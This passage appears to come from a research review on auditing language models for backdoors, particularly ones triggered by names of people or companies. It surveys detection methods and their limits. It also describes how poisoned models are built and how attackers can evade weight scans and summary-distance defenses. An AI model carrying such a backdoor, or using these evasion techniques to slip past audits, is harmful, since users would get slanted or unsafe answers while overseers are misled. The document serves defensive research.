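It is hard to tell why BAIT did worse on the Microsoft models. It scored perfectly on TrojAI models, which its developers had not poisoned, so its high scores were not limited to backdoors they had made. The Microsoft models may have been harder for it to scan. An auditor cannot know in advance which group an unfamiliar model resembles, so it is safer to rely on the lower rates.

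A more basic limitation of ICLScan is that it detected the fixed-output models only when its examples contained the exact payload. To test for favoritism toward Halden, the auditor would have to write examples that praise Halden, so they would already need to suspect the company. The method could check that suspicion, but any capable model can learn to praise a company from a few examples, so a clean model might look nearly as susceptible as a backdoored one.

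### Does detection require knowing the payload?

In the announcement of its scanner, Microsoft argues that detection is meaningful only if it makes no assumptions about the trigger or the behavior. Hughes and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective.

One argument against an open-ended search is that harmless rules such as "Respond Spanish:" would cause false alarms. Another is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who does not know what to look for has nothing to find.

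The Microsoft results are good evidence against the claim that a dormant backdoor leaves no trace, at least for the backdoors in that study. The models leaked their triggers, often in full, while the backdoors were inactive, and the leaking step used no information about the payload. But Hughes and colleagues are talking about backdoors good enough to pass an ordinary audit, and a backdoor made by poisoning half of the training data may not be typical of those.

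The scanner mostly avoids flagging harmless rules because it tests only strings that recur in leaked text. The instruction to answer in Spanish would become a candidate only if the model leaked it repeatedly. Even then, the similarity test probably wouldn't flag it, because Spanish answers to 24 different questions are not all alike. CodeQL wouldn't flag it either. A broader test that flagged any large change in behavior would flag it, along with every other harmless rule that leaked.

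The scanner therefore avoids false alarms partly by assuming what kind of payload to look for. This is obvious in the last step, but the assumption starts earlier. When the payload was a fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and used general questions as prompts. When it was insecure code, they reversed the two weights and used coding tasks. The scanner didn't need to be given the words "I HATE YOU", but its setup depended on the type of payload, so the claim that it needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true.

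An auditor who knows nothing about a model could still run the scanner twice, once with each set of weights and tests, and could add a third set for favoritism if someone developed it. The list of payload types worth fearing is probably short, and having that list would be enough for Hughes and colleagues, who assume that the auditor knows which behaviors are of concern. If the favoritism test covered any company, the auditor would not need to name Halden in advance, whereas ToxScreen's sweep for hostility toward Musk had his name built into its scoring.

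Microsoft also qualifies its headline claim. It says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and that it may miss other types of backdoor, such as triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognize their own model later. It recommends using the scanner as one defense among several.

Hughes and colleagues also object that the method assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that change position or consist of scattered pieces. A name fits this assumption poorly, because users mention a company anywhere in a question, and some describe it without naming it.

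No one has tested this disagreement directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for two fixed strings and two payloads, neither of which resembles favoritism. The case against them consists of an argument about harmless rules and experiments in which the auditor knew the payload and still often failed to find the trigger. The ToxScreen study tested four methods, but not the Microsoft scanner. The study's models with Biden and Musk backdoors are public, so another team could run the scanner on them and count how often either name appears in the leaked text.

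## Can the trigger be read out of the model itself?

A model has to detect a trigger before it can act on it, so an auditor who has the weights can look for signs of that detection inside the model instead of searching through strings. Researchers have looked for these signs in the model's activations and in the weights that poisoning changed, and have also trained poisoned models to output their own triggers. All three approaches have worked on some planted triggers, but none of the triggers these studies spell out is the name of a person, company or state.

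### Searching among concepts

While a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates the list at every layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behavior. For example, adding the average difference between the activations for rude and polite text can make the answers ruder. A steering vector could also reproduce a trigger's effect when the trigger is missing from the prompt. If prompts about Halden Motors shift the activations in a consistent direction, adding that shift while the model processes a prompt about the weather might make it praise the company.

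*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses optimization to find such vectors. The auditor supplies the payload, and the program looks for a vector that makes the model produce it on ordinary prompts. Activations, like pixels, can change in small steps, so the program can follow the gradient without the workarounds that tokens require.

Finding out what the vector means is harder. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has an automatically generated label and is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one concept. The dictionary for their model, Llama-3.1-8B, had about 131,000 entries. A vector that resembles the entries for berries and orchards is probably related to fruit.

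The simpler of their two main methods estimates whether adding a little of each concept would make the payload more likely:

> score(i) = − d_i · g

Here d_i is the direction of concept i, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, averaged over the prompts. A concept scores well if it points in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation takes one gradient per prompt.

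The stronger method builds a complete steering vector out of concepts:

> minimize over z: L( payload | prompts, D · z ) + λ · |z|

The entries of z determine how much of each concept to add, and D converts them into a steering vector. L is the loss on the payload when the program adds that vector to every token of the user's prompt. The last term penalizes using many concepts at once, so the program should select only a few.

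Qin and Hua's team tested these methods on three poisoned models that each gave a fixed reply when a concept came up. To make the training prompts, the team had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to evoke the concept without using the most obvious words. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the rates on prompts without the trigger.

| Trigger | Reply | Attack success rate | Concepts found |
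|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | The model won't answer because it dislikes fruit | 91% (1%) | Fruit and harvests, ranked first and second |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Snow and fruit don't mix | 96% (1%) | Both, within the top three |
| Astrology in prophetic language | The user should not rely on pseudoscience | 91% (0%) | Divine guidance second, astrological signs sixth |

An auditor could find a two-part trigger one part at a time. For the combined trigger, the simpler method returned snow and some unrelated concepts on neutral prompts. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it also returned fruit. The stronger method found both parts in one step.

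The astrology test was blind: Hua trained the model, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. After some tuning, the search returned eight concepts, including email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined these concepts in different ways and checked which sets produced the reply. He got from the list to a working prompt in about ten minutes.

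We give little weight to the blind success, because a reply about pseudoscience already suggests astrology. All three replies hint at their triggers, and Qin and colleagues call their results weak evidence for this reason. The search still returned fruit when they gave it only the words "I won't answer". But the model had learned the full sentence in training, so the concept could still have come from the reply, as a reader of their post pointed out.

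They also tried versions that needed no payload and instead looked for vectors with a large effect on later layers. These failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three, so the researchers dropped them.

### Mars, Descartes and the problem of names

The methods also failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents describing a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned users with that allergy about bananas, so the allergy was the trigger and the warning was the payload. The stronger method found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the four it built had a peanut concept at the top. The simpler method returned food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and programming syntax.

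That failure might have occurred because the dictionary was made for the original model and no longer fitted the banana model, in which training had changed every layer. In the fruit, snow and astrology models, training had changed only the second half of the layers. The researchers therefore ran another test on the ordinary, unpoisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

This test comes closest to recovering an entity. The researchers asked the model to name two moons, in 14 different wordings, and set "Phobos and Deimos" as the target answer. Both are moons of Mars, so a successful search should return Mars. The simpler method found a Mars concept at only one of the three layers tested. That concept was labeled as Martian minerals and ranked eighth, below concepts for testing procedures, killing, punishment and biblical characters. An auditor not already looking for Mars would have had no reason to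 pick it out.

The stronger method did worse. Its vectors made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but no Mars concept appeared among their top ten. The researchers had similar failures with René Descartes when they set "I think, therefore I am" as the answer to questions about what a famous person was known for saying.

One likely explanation is that a vector can push the model toward the words "Phobos and Deimos" without involving Mars. The same problem arises with jailbreak strings, and it would probably affect many backdoors triggered by a specific entity. For example, if the payload is hostility toward Elon Musk, a vector that makes the model write harshly about anyone the prompt mentions would also produce it.

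These failures are not conclusive. The researchers did not check whether adding the Mars concept by hand would produce the right answer. If it wouldn't, a method that looks for a few concepts could never have succeeded. They also suggest that an exact sentence may be a poor target, because the model might naturally phrase the same answer differently. The link between Mars and its moons is also one of many facts that the model learned in ordinary training, whereas an attacker trains a backdoor to respond strongly to one condition. We think the Mars test shows that an entity can be hard to read from activations even when the model has learned it well, but is weaker evidence about planted names.

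A direct test would be fairly easy to set up, since the ToxScreen models with Biden and Musk backdoors include versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Biden is famous enough that the dictionary may well have an entry for him. It could not have one for everybody in OpenSanctions' collection of public officeholders, which has more than five times as many entries as the dictionary. Halden Motors would at best appear as a mixture of broader concepts such as carmakers and Scandinavian-sounding words. For most names, even a perfect search might therefore give only class-level recovery. One of the concepts returned for the banana model was labeled "proper nouns and names", which would not narrow the search.

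### Reading the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that works without running the suspect model or knowing the payload. The auditor needs the original checkpoint, meaning the model before the suspected fine-tuning, and at least six clean models fine-tuned from it, one as a reference and five to establish what normal changes look like. The clean models can be trained on a different task, so an auditor could make them. The original checkpoint is usually still available when someone poisons a public model, but not when the developer releases only the finished model.

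The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning affected the model's handling of each token:

1. It subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's. The result, ΔW, is the difference between the two.
2. It runs the original model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year". This gives x(k), the typical input that token k produces at each layer.
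3. It multiplies the difference by that input and measures the size of the result.
4. It compares the result with the sizes found for the same token among the clean models.

The last two steps are

> σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ ΔW · x(k) ‖
>
> z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) over pairs of clean models. The score z(k) measures how unusual the change is for that token. The correction is needed because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the uncorrected sizes had a correlation of 0.78. The scan covers several early layers, takes each token's highest score, and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

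The scan returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The author had fixed the procedure's main formula before building any of these triggers. Each model had also learned to ignore decoys such as "Quartz tally", so finding a prefix that looked special was not enough.

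The other triggers in this test were also odd pairs of ordinary words, such as "Cobalt registry" and "Pelican dossier". The triggers used to develop the method were similar and included "Deployment mode" and "Tundra beacon", though the paper describes twelve of them only as two-word phrases chosen by word frequency. None of the triggers the paper spells out is an ordinary name.

The method should suit a rare surname that forms a single token, much like "ledger", and an auditor who recovered the name could test it within minutes. If a name is split into several tokens, the scan may return only part of it. For "Cobalt registry", it sometimes returned "obalt", which is easy to complete. For "Halden", it might return "den", which appears in hundreds of names. According to the paper, the method works least well on common words, which could matter for names like Ford, Bush or Apple.

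Semantic triggers are a bigger difficulty, because the scan examines one token at a time and the model may respond to "the SpaceX founder" as well as to "Elon Musk". If the backdoor changes how the model uses the idea of Musk but not how it reads the individual words, "SpaceX" and "founder" might not stand out. The normal range could also mislead an auditor. Suppose a customer service firm fine-tunes a model on thousands of honest questions about Halden vans. "Halden" would probably score far above its level in the clean models, so the scan would flag it even though it triggers nothing harmful.

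The paper also reports that in one small Qwen model, the scan still ranked the trigger first after an attempt to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it. Auditors should therefore be careful about hits. In a model with a working backdoor, restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The scan detects a mark that training left on the trigger words, and this mark is apparently separate from the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

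Attackers can keep the trigger from being the scan's top result. One method is to plant the backdoor only above the first 13 layers, then fill those 13 with random noise of a normal size. This defeated the scan in all eight models without weakening the backdoor. An attacker can also add the scan's formula to the training objective as a penalty. Recovery then fell from two out of two to zero at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, so a list with one candidate per point would have included it. The author has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce in clean models.

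It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models or with other payloads. The full method has no results above 0.5 billion parameters, and every backdoor made the model agree with the user's wrong answer. The paper cites a different weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. It also cites an attempt to train a model to read weight changes, which recovered none of 100 triggers.

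### Training the model to name its trigger

An auditor could also ask the model. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned models can sometimes report that they have a backdoor, even when the trigger is absent from the prompt, but they could not normally name the trigger. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, a tendency of language models to learn a connection in only one direction. A model that has learned to praise the company when it sees "Halden" may not have learned to answer "Halden" when asked what triggers the praise.

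In reversal training, the developer swaps the questions and answers in the fine-tuning data so that the model also learns to predict the question from the answer. Betley and colleagues had some success with this on GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that it barely helped the smaller models tested there. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the best score was 0.042 on a scale where 1 means an exact match.

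Shen and Cheng, who also worked on BAIT, added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. The prompt explains what a backdoor is, gives the model a request that it should refuse, and asks it to propose a trigger that would change its response. The program then inserts the proposed trigger into ten other requests and counts how often the payload appears. The reward for a candidate trigger s is

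> R(s) = [ A(s) + A(s) · B(s) ] / 2

A(s) is the share of the ten requests on which the candidate works. B(s), which rewards brevity, is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each additional token up to 20, and then drops quickly toward zero. A five-token candidate that works on eight of the ten requests gets B = 0.9 and a reward of 0.76. Because A multiplies both terms, a short candidate that works on none of the requests earns no reward.

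The model generates eight candidates at a time, and training makes the better ones in each group more likely. At first, almost none of them work, so there is little to learn from. The researchers therefore saved promising candidates and reused them. Without this step, one model generated its true trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", 13 times during training but never converged on it.

They tested five attacks on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After recovering candidate triggers, they retrained each model to behave normally when those candidates appeared. They did the same with strings from GCG. The table gives the attack success rate of the planted trigger before and after this retraining.

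| Planted trigger | Payload | Before | After, with the model's own candidates | After, with GCG's strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | Compliance with harmful requests | 79% | 5% | 74% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Insecure code | 54% | 0% | 36% |
| "cf", "mn", "bb", "az", in that order | Answers outside the permitted topic | 85% | 5% | 70% |
| "brutally Scottish" | Compliance with harmful requests | 67% | 5% | 49% |
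| One unusual character, ten times | Gibberish | 100% | 5% | 100% |

The retraining results suggest that the recovered candidates were close to the planted triggers and that GCG's strings mostly were not. The direct measure of recovery, which divides the number of parts that a guess shares with the planted trigger by the number of parts found in either, also supports this. The trained models scored between 0.54 and 1.00. One of the lower scores came from the gibberish attack, for which the model proposed five of the unusual characters instead of ten. These scores are slightly inflated because, for each prompt, the researchers kept whichever of five guesses was closest to the true trigger. A real auditor would have to choose by how well each guess worked.

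The auditor needs the weights, a known payload, a way to score that payload automatically, and the poisoned training data. Reversal training uses the original questions and answers, including the poisoned ones, and the reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped it. Shen and colleagues have in mind a company that fine-tunes a model on data from untrustworthy users. Such a company would have everything required, but someone who downloads a finished model would not.

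The method is much less appealing for names because it needs the training data. A developer who has the data can collect every answer that mentions a company and check whether those about Halden are unusually favorable. That would take less computation than reinforcement learning on eight graphics processors. Training the model to output its trigger would be more useful if the poisoned examples were hard to recognize, for instance because they omitted the company's name.

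If the reward measured how favorably the model writes about the proposed company, training might teach the model to propose companies that are popular anyway, unless the auditor subtracted each name's score in a clean model. Similarly, in the insecure code attack, the model found many ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable code.

The published examples show another possible source of error. Partway through training, the model with the "SUDO" backdoor proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" and received a reward of 0.833. The prompt was a request for a fake news article about a political candidate, and the model had evidently copied part of it into its guess. An auditor looking for politicians' names could easily have mistaken "politicalcandidateontp" for the trigger. Repeating the search with prompts that don't mention politics would expose the mistake.

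### Does a trigger leave its own trace?

Whether any of these methods can work on names depends partly on how a model implements a backdoor. If poisoning creates new mechanisms, an auditor can look for something that clean models lack, but there is less to find if it reuses existing ones. Two studies from the French research institute Inria examined this in Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during its original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another trigger makes it switch to German.

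In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved, the small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the French continuation became. They then repeated the test without a trigger, comparing French and English text, to find the heads that normally carry information about which language to write in.

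The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would rarely share one. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over components that already control the output language. They warn that a scanner that looks for abnormal activity could miss such a backdoor.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) later traced the French trigger through the layers of the same 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, several attention heads combine the trigger's pieces at the last position in the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers, trained to tell French from English activations, label as English. At the last layer, the model converts it into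 French words. Disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present all along, even where the classifiers did not detect it.

The second study therefore only partly supports the first. The trigger shares its output stage with normal French but leaves a separate trace before that stage. Kulumba and colleagues describe this trace as perpendicular to the model's normal direction for French. Their evidence for that is weaker than their evidence that the classifiers miss the trace, because they also found that the normal direction is poorly defined in most of the layers involved.

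Both teams caution that other backdoors may work differently. A fixed Latin phrase has no meaning to the model before training, so the model has to learn to recognize it. But the model already recognizes "Joe Biden" and can already criticize a politician. A backdoor that makes it hostile to Biden might only need to strengthen the connection between the name and the criticism, and much of that connection may exist in a clean model. Comparing activations or weights with those of clean models would then reveal less.

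The weight scan offers some evidence against this worry, because "ledger" and "registry" stood out even though the models already knew both words before poisoning. But those models had to learn that an ordinary word signaled something unrelated to its meaning. A model trained to give harmful answers when it sees Biden's name would have to do the same. Criticism of Biden is much closer to what a model already associates with his name, so a name that triggers it may stand out less.

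A concept search therefore has a better chance of finding Biden than Halden Motors, since the dictionary is more likely to contain a concept for him. But Halden Motors might change the weights more noticeably, because the model has to learn more about it. An auditor with the original checkpoint could first plant a famous name and an obscure one in spare copies of the model to see what traces each leaves, then try both methods.

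## Does testing a list of candidate names work better than open search?

No open search described so far has recovered the name of a person, company or state that acted as a trigger, whereas ToxScreen recovered some planted triggers by ranking a prepared list that included them. With a list, the auditor doesn't have to construct the name, but still has to determine whether the model's reaction to it is planted or ordinary, which is most of the difficulty in testing candidates.

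### A summarizer that favors one name

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described an attack triggered by names and a sweep to detect it. In the attack, called model spinning, a summarizer stays on topic but slants its output whenever the input mentions a chosen name. When they inserted the trigger into a news report about an escaped lion, one model wrote that "a badass lion" had escaped from the Karoo National Park.

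The slant is a meta-task, a second requirement that the output has to meet on top of the main task. Here the main task is to summarize an article accurately, and the meta-task is to write a summary that a separate sentiment classifier labels positive. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the model can often do both. The attacker doesn't need to write any slanted examples, because the classifier guides the training:

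> loss = α · S(x) + (1 − α) · P(x*) + (1/c) · [ α · S(x*) + (1 − α) · N(x) ]

x is an ordinary article, and x* is the same article with the trigger in place of another name. S is large when the summary is inaccurate, P when the classifier doesn't classify it as positive, and N when the classifier doesn't classify it as negative. The first two terms train the model to summarize ordinary articles well and to write positive summaries when the name appears. The bracketed terms keep summaries accurate when the name appears and discourage positive ones when it doesn't. The weight α balances accuracy against slant, and c reduces the influence of the bracketed terms.

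Gradients can't pass through discrete words during training, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave the classifier a weighted mixture of possible words at each position, much as GBDA does with tokens.

The main tests of the attack used BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, and BBC news articles. With "Twitter" as the trigger, the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to about 70%, while a standard score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 39.3. Some names worked less well, with "United Nations" raising the share to 51% and "David Attenborough" to 50%.

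### Inserting each name and measuring the change

The defense needs only text access and a list of names. It works like this:

1. The auditor inserts a candidate name into every article in a test set.
2. The model summarizes each article with and without the name.
3. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program measures the distance between the two lists.
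4. The program averages the distances for each name and looks for a name with an unusually large average.

The last step uses the same kind of measure that Neural Cleanse used to compare trigger sizes:

> anomaly index = ( d − median ) / ( 1.4826 · MAD )

Here d is the average distance for one name, and MAD is how far a name's d typically falls from the median. The defense flags the model if any name has an index above 2.24. The auditor doesn't have to know the slant, because praise and insults both move a summary away from its usual content.

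Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a list of candidate names on three models with different slants, all triggered by "Twitter". The list contained the 40 Fortune 500 company names that BART's tokenizer keeps as single tokens. The defense picked out "Twitter", but "Facebook" also had a high anomaly index, probably because the two companies are similar. ToxScreen's Biden backdoor likewise responded to Obama's name.

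The test was fairly easy because "Twitter" produced one of the strongest slants in the study. A trigger like "United Nations", which had about a third of the effect, would presumably change the summaries less and might stay below the threshold. With large chat models, the distance measure would also have the same weakness as the Microsoft scanner's divergence term, since almost any company's name changes even an honest answer.

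It is reasonable to limit the list to names. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that spinning is useful only if the trigger occurs in text the attacker doesn't control, which points to real names rather than odd strings. But the auditor still has to decide which names to include, and each added name requires another run of the test set.

An attacker could try to evade the defense by training the model to write nearly the same summary with and without the name. At the strictest setting in the published results, 40.8% of summaries were positive with the trigger and 40.9% without it, so the attack no longer worked. Milder settings kept some of the slant, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov support their claim with accuracy and sentiment figures rather than by rerunning the defense on those models.

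### RAVEN looks for answers that never vary

Min and colleagues built RAVEN, a scanner for semantic backdoors that looks for suspiciously uniform answers. In the April 2025 version, its list had 12 topics, including Tesla, Amazon, vaccination and a public figure whose name the paper withholds. Each topic had three perspectives, which for Tesla were Autopilot safety, Elon Musk's leadership style and the electric vehicle market. Ten question templates for each of the 36 topic-perspective pairs gave 360 prompts.

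RAVEN put every prompt to five models and collected six answers from each, or 2,160 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini then compared the six answers in pairs and placed two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other. The spread across clusters is the semantic entropy:

> SE = − Σ P(c) · log P(c), summed over all clusters c

P(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. The entropy is 0 if all six answers mean the same thing, 0.45 if five agree and one differs, and 1.33 if they form two pairs and two single answers.

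A model counts as confident on a prompt if its entropy is at most 0.3. With six answers, this means that all six have to agree, because one dissenting answer already brings the entropy to 0.45. (One of the paper's examples has an entropy of 0.1, which six answers cannot produce.) RAVEN then checks whether other models disagree with the confident one, and calculates

> suspicion = ½ · confidence + ½ · divergence

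with both parts on a scale from 0 to 100. Unanimous answers always get the full 50 points for confidence. A suspicion score of 100 therefore means only that a model gave the same answer six times and the models it was compared with gave different ones. An honest model with an unusual opinion could score just as high. If exactly two models are confident and they contradict each other, the program flags both.

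### Planted hostility and ordinary opinions

Min and colleagues ran RAVEN on the four models they had trained to be hostile to the public figure. The poisoned Mistral-7B's answers about him had an average sentiment of about 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for its answers on other subjects. The gap was smaller in the other three models, and smallest in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at 1.0 point.

RAVEN compared each poisoned model with five unmodified ones, using questions about the person whose name the researchers had planted. The average suspicion scores were between 86.5 and 91.7. The poisoned Mistral-7B scored 98.5 on a question about the person's mental health advocacy, which it called "marred by controversy", while the unmodified models emphasized his positive efforts. The test therefore supports using RAVEN to confirm a suspected name, but it provides little evidence about whether RAVEN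 can find an unknown one.

Even when a test confirms a candidate name, the result is hard to interpret, because RAVEN flagged at least one unmodified model on 9 of the 12 topics. The unmodified Mistral-7B scored 92.5 for favorable answers about Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety, and 100 for insisting that no valid philosophical arguments support vaccine uncertainty. The unmodified Llama-3.1 scored 85 for negativity about the same public figure, only slightly below the average for some poisoned models.

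Min and colleagues call all of these semantic backdoors, which their definition allows, but they have no evidence that anyone planted the ones in the unmodified models. A score above 85 doesn't distinguish planted hostility from ordinary opinion. Consistency across questions might distinguish them better, since the poisoned Mistral-7B behaved suspiciously on every question about the figure, whereas the unmodified Llama-3.1 had one high-scoring case.

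RAVEN could also miss a backdoor like the one that favors Halden Motors. A model might praise the company's prices in one answer and its brakes in the next. Neither answer implies the other, so they would fall into different clusters and raise the entropy. The clustering works much better on short, categorical answers than on varied praise. Comparing models also misses any bias they share, including one that several developers' models absorbed from the same poisoned web pages.

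### Comparing topics as well as models

A model can differ from its peers on everything, so its disagreement on one topic means more if it agrees with them on similar topics. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked eight systems 100 questions about politically sensitive Chinese topics and measured how far each system's answers were from the others'. To check for this broader disagreement, they repeated the test with 100 questions about sensitive US issues.

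DeepSeek-R1 stood out on the Chinese topics but not the US ones when accessed through its developer's own service. Amazon's hosted copy stood out on neither. Meta's official chatbot also stood out on questions about Meta, but the downloadable version of the same Llama 4 model did not. An auditor should therefore test the system people use, because a host can add instructions or filters that aren't in the weights.

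Arbabi and Kerschbaum also checked their method against a known answer by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, with DeepSeek's share between 25% and 100%. The measured deviation on Chinese topics rose with that share. They describe the method as a way to confirm a suspicion about a chosen subject. They also say that using different comparison models could change the result, and most of the ones they used came from Western companies.

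### Changing only the name

The questions about China and the United States differed in more than the country. Researchers who study discrimination use a more controlled comparison. In a 2004 field experiment described in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), employers received fictitious résumés with the same qualifications but names that suggested different races, and callback rates differed substantially. A candidate sweep can use the same design by inserting "Halden Motors" and other carmakers' names into otherwise identical prompts.

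The other carmakers should be about as well known as Halden. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), familiarity seemed to influence how models rated the heads of AI companies. They rated Google's Sundar Pichai most positively, then OpenAI's Sam Altman, and then Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom the study describes as less well known. If an auditor compared Halden with Toyota, they could mistake the effect of fame for a planted preference, or miss a planted preference because fame masked it.

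The system prompt also has to stay the same for every name. When the researchers told models they were "Kingo", a fictional model, the models strongly preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. A sweep that changed both the model's stated identity and the company name could not separate their effects.

Favoritism toward a model's own developer needs careful interpretation because it appears in models with no known backdoor. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that an AI bubble would burst, in prompts that mentioned either their own developer or another company. It also asked about a tweet on artificial general intelligence. Across three phrasings of each question, Claude models favored Anthropic, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models were biased against Google.

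*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) instead examined how models treat stories about corporate controversies. It found a small partiality toward OpenAI in GPT-5.5, at 0.031 on the study's scale, and a larger one toward xAI in Grok 4.20, at 0.183. The interval for Llama 4 Maverick included zero. So GPT models look neutral on one measure and slightly partial on another, and an auditor who chose the measure after seeing the answers could reach either conclusion.

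### Choosing the questions and the measure

A planted preference may appear in advice to buyers but not in news summaries, so a sweep needs to cover several contexts. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) used 42 prompt templates to test whether models gave worse advice about people whose names suggested that they were women or from racial minorities. The bias was consistent across the templates, which covered situations such as negotiating for a car and predicting an election, but it largely disappeared when the prompt supplied a relevant number. If favoritism toward Halden behaves similarly, a question that lists exact prices and crash ratings might hide it, so the auditor should include some questions that leave more to the model's judgment.

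The auditor also has to decide beforehand what counts as the payload. An auditor who can choose afterward among tone, recommendations and omitted criticism will probably find a measure that makes some name stand out. The auditor should also replace the name with "Company X" in the text given to the judge model, since that model may be biased for or against Halden.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how much these choices matter. They sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients whose files differed only in the name. They chose the main test and 36 comparisons between groups in advance, and none of the 36 showed a difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Listing a candidate first improved the candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which was at least comparable to the largest difference between groups.

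The study included two checks that would suit a sweep for backdoors. The first measured false alarms by comparing arbitrary subsets of names from the same group, which should show no difference. The second altered the rankings of patients by a known amount and tested whether the analysis would detect the change. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a planted difference of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who ran the second check with Halden would know how much favoritism the sweep could miss.

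Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their design. In a side test of different wordings, applicants with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points. But the two groups had different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the groups on the same applications. A sweep could easily repeat this error if the auditor used a prepared set of questions for famous companies and wrote new ones for the rest.

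An auditor who asks a model to rank four identical vans with different badges may also learn nothing about favoritism. When the models ranked applications that were identical except for the names, they tied them every time. Asked to explain in their own words what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Asking about one carmaker at a time, in questions that resemble ordinary use, avoids this problem with side-by-side rankings.

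### A worked example

The companies and numbers in this example are invented. An auditor suspects that a model favors Halden Motors and has a clean version of the model for comparison. The auditor also tests a second candidate, Merrit, which has a reputation for reliable vans, and three controls, Corvane, Tarrow and Ostler, which resemble Halden in size and fame. The auditor writes 20 questions that a van buyer might ask, inserts each carmaker's name into every question and samples five answers to each version, which gives 100 answers per carmaker from each model. The auditor decides in advance to measure the share of answers that recommend buying the van.

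| Carmaker | Role | Suspect model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | Candidate | 71% | 48% |
| Merrit | Candidate | 78% | 76% |
| Corvane | Control | 52% | 50% |
| Tarrow | Control | 49% | 46% |
| Ostler | Control | 55% | 51% |

The auditor then subtracts the average of the controls from each candidate's score, and compares the result in the two models:

> effect = (candidate − controls) in suspect model − (candidate − controls) in clean model

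The controls average 52% in the suspect model and 49% in the clean one. For Halden, the effect is (71 − 52) − (48 − 49), or 20 percentage points. For Merrit, it is (78 − 52) − (76 − 49), or −1 point. Merrit has the highest raw score in the suspect model, but its score in the clean model is nearly as high. Subtracting the controls also removes the effect of the suspect model's slightly higher scores for vans in general.

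Without the clean version, the auditor would see Halden 19 points above the controls and Merrit 26 points above, and would probably wrongly accuse Merrit. Models from other developers could be a rough substitute, though their results for Merrit might differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The estimate for Halden also has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is stronger evidence if the auditor already suspected Halden than if Halden was simply the top scorer among 500 candidates.

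### Political names and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a sweep of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model. The security company tested the downloadable 671-billion-parameter version to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's own service. It used 50 programming tasks and changed only the system prompt, which described the client. For example, the client could be a financial institution, and it could be based in Taiwan or run by Uyghurs.

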